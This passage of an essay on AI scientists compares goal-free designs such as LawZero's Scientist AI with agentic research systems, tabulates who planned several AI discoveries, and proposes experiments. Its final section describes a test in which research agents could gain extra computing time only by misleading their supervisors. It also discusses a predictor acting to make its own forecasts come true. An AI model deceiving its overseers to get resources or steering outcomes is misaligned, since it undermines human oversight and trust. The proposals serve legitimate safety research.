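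The bigger problem for science is that people can only approve steps they understand. Someone supervising AlphaZero move by move might well have vetoed the queen retreat that kept White's advantage. In the work on the zeta function, Claude's coordinator at first thought the record-breaking idea was wrong. A supervisor can ask for more explanation before deciding, which will rescue some good ideas but take more time. In his review of Soares's essay, Byrnes calls the approach sound in principle but doubts that it is practical.

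### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero wants the central part of the system to have no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain events and estimate probabilities without acting to achieve anything. One use would be to speed up human scientists' work. In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, the actions open to a system. They aim for as much intelligence as possible and very little of the other two.

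The design has a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which estimates their probabilities. Before training, the developers rewrite the data to separate facts from claims. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain person said so, and the estimator must infer whether the claim is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of asking for the chance of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and getting 0.05.

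Training must also never reward the estimator for the effects of its answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then deliberately plays badly to make the prediction come true. Fornasiere and colleagues propose avoiding this by asking the estimator during training what would happen if it gave various answers, regardless of which answer it actually gives. They say getting accurate replies to these hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

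LawZero bases the design on an idealised theorist, or better still a theory, rather than on real scientists, who have allegiances and ambitions. A theory is the better model since the laws of physics can be used to predict where an apple will fall without any preference being involved. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives some support to separating prediction from goals. It argues that extremely good predictors will make similar predictions, because there is only one world to predict, while minds that are extremely good at steering may pursue quite different outcomes.

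But predicting is only part of science. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine two theories that fit all past observations equally well, and say that their system would simply average the two. A human scientist would look for an experiment to decide between them. So on its own the system isn't an AI scientist in the usual sense, and someone else has to plan the experiments.

A short program could do some of that planning. Suppose the two theories are equally likely, and the estimator gives a test a 0.9 probability of coming out positive if the first is true and 0.1 if the second is. The test would then provide about 0.53 bits of information on average. A test with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would provide only 0.03 bits. The program could get these probabilities from the estimator for every test on a list, then choose the most informative test that people had approved. LawZero accepts this kind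 of agency as long as it is in code that people can inspect.

This is a good answer to the claim that an AI must have hidden goals to choose experiments. But someone or something still has to think of tests worth listing, and a program that keeps running the best one is steering, in Soares's sense, towards knowledge. Scientist AI therefore mostly moves the planning elsewhere rather than removing it. LawZero is still building it, so we don't know whether it would be as good at research as an agent. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio reports being more convinced than ever that such a machine is possible, but Scientist AI hasn't made any discoveries yet.

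### Who did the planning in AI discoveries

Discoveries by existing systems show how far the planning has already moved from people to machines.

| Discovery | Who chose the problem | Who allocated computing or laboratory time | Who changed course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions of yeast genes (Adam) | People | Adam, on equipment people provided | Adam, by updating its hypotheses |
| Large cap sets (FunSearch) | People | A fixed program | People, who restricted the search to symmetric solutions |
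| Zeros of the zeta function (Claude) | A person, who had asked for the full Riemann hypothesis | Claude, among about 60 subagents | Claude, between requests to keep going |
| Breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations (OpenAI) | Staff | Staff | Agents within each group, and staff between groups |
| A new use for optical equipment (AHOIS) | AHOIS, in answer to an open question | AHOIS, subject to a human veto | AHOIS, after criticism from one of its agents |
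| Results on broad topics (Gusev and Bernal Neira) | Agents, within a topic people gave them | Agents, with tools people gave them | Agents |

Planning within a problem is now common in research agents, and in the last two rows the agents also chose the problem. People supplied the resources every time. Bisht and colleagues similarly observe that in other well-known cases, including the drug that Robin suggested for macular degeneration, people specified the problem, provided the data and defined success. They don't think this limitation is merely temporary, at least outside mathematics.

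The pattern is weak evidence for that conclusion. Developers give their systems problems they want solved, and few would pay for a laboratory that chose its own. The fact that a system has never had to choose a problem doesn't show that it can't. Developers are also starting to automate the choice. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (Khosrowi, 2025) describes efforts to build machine-learning systems that help set the research agenda.

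Bisht and colleagues have better evidence about whether AI can change course. They cite a 2025 study by Ding and Li in which language models in simulated research could extend known results but consistently failed to notice anomalies that should have made them drop a hypothesis. They also cite Ríos-García and others (2026), who found that when AI agents did scientific tasks, the underlying model's measured reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the surrounding system of tools and roles for only 1.5%. If that holds generally, adding a planner around a weak model won't help much. Newer models may be better at changing course, as Claude's rescue of a failed plan for the zeta function suggests, but that was in mathematics, where an agent can find out quickly that it is wrong.

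### Evidence that would separate the positions

Researchers could now test the disagreement between Soares and Drexler. They could give the same model a research project lasting several weeks, once as a persistent agent and once as a set of short-lived services that a fixed program calls in turn, with the same total computation. They would then introduce setbacks, such as a broken instrument or a false result in the literature. If the services fell further behind the agent with each setback, that would support Soares. If they kept up through fifty setbacks, the persistence that Soares links to success would be needed only in the program that calls them, as Drexler proposes.

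A small version of Byrnes's box is also feasible. The virtual world would need unfamiliar physical laws so that the models couldn't rely on what people have written. The models would retrain on their own notes, with some groups keeping the notes that best predicted experimental results and others keeping the notes that helped them gather resources. Bengio's approach implies that selecting for prediction could be enough for science. Byrnes expects that any setup that keeps working will either start with models that pursue goals ruthlessly or produce them, so the researchers would also have to test the models afterwards on tasks unrelated to science.

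The most direct test of planning over the world would offer research agents extra computing time that they could get only by misleading their supervisors. If success at long projects brings a general drive to remove obstacles, agents that can finish month-long projects should mislead their supervisors to get the extra time more often than agents that can manage only a day's work. The two groups would need otherwise similar training, as far as possible, because a model can also learn to respect its supervisors. The projects would also have to be possible without the extra time. Otherwise, agents that refused it would fail because they had too little computing power, and this would look like a lack of drive.
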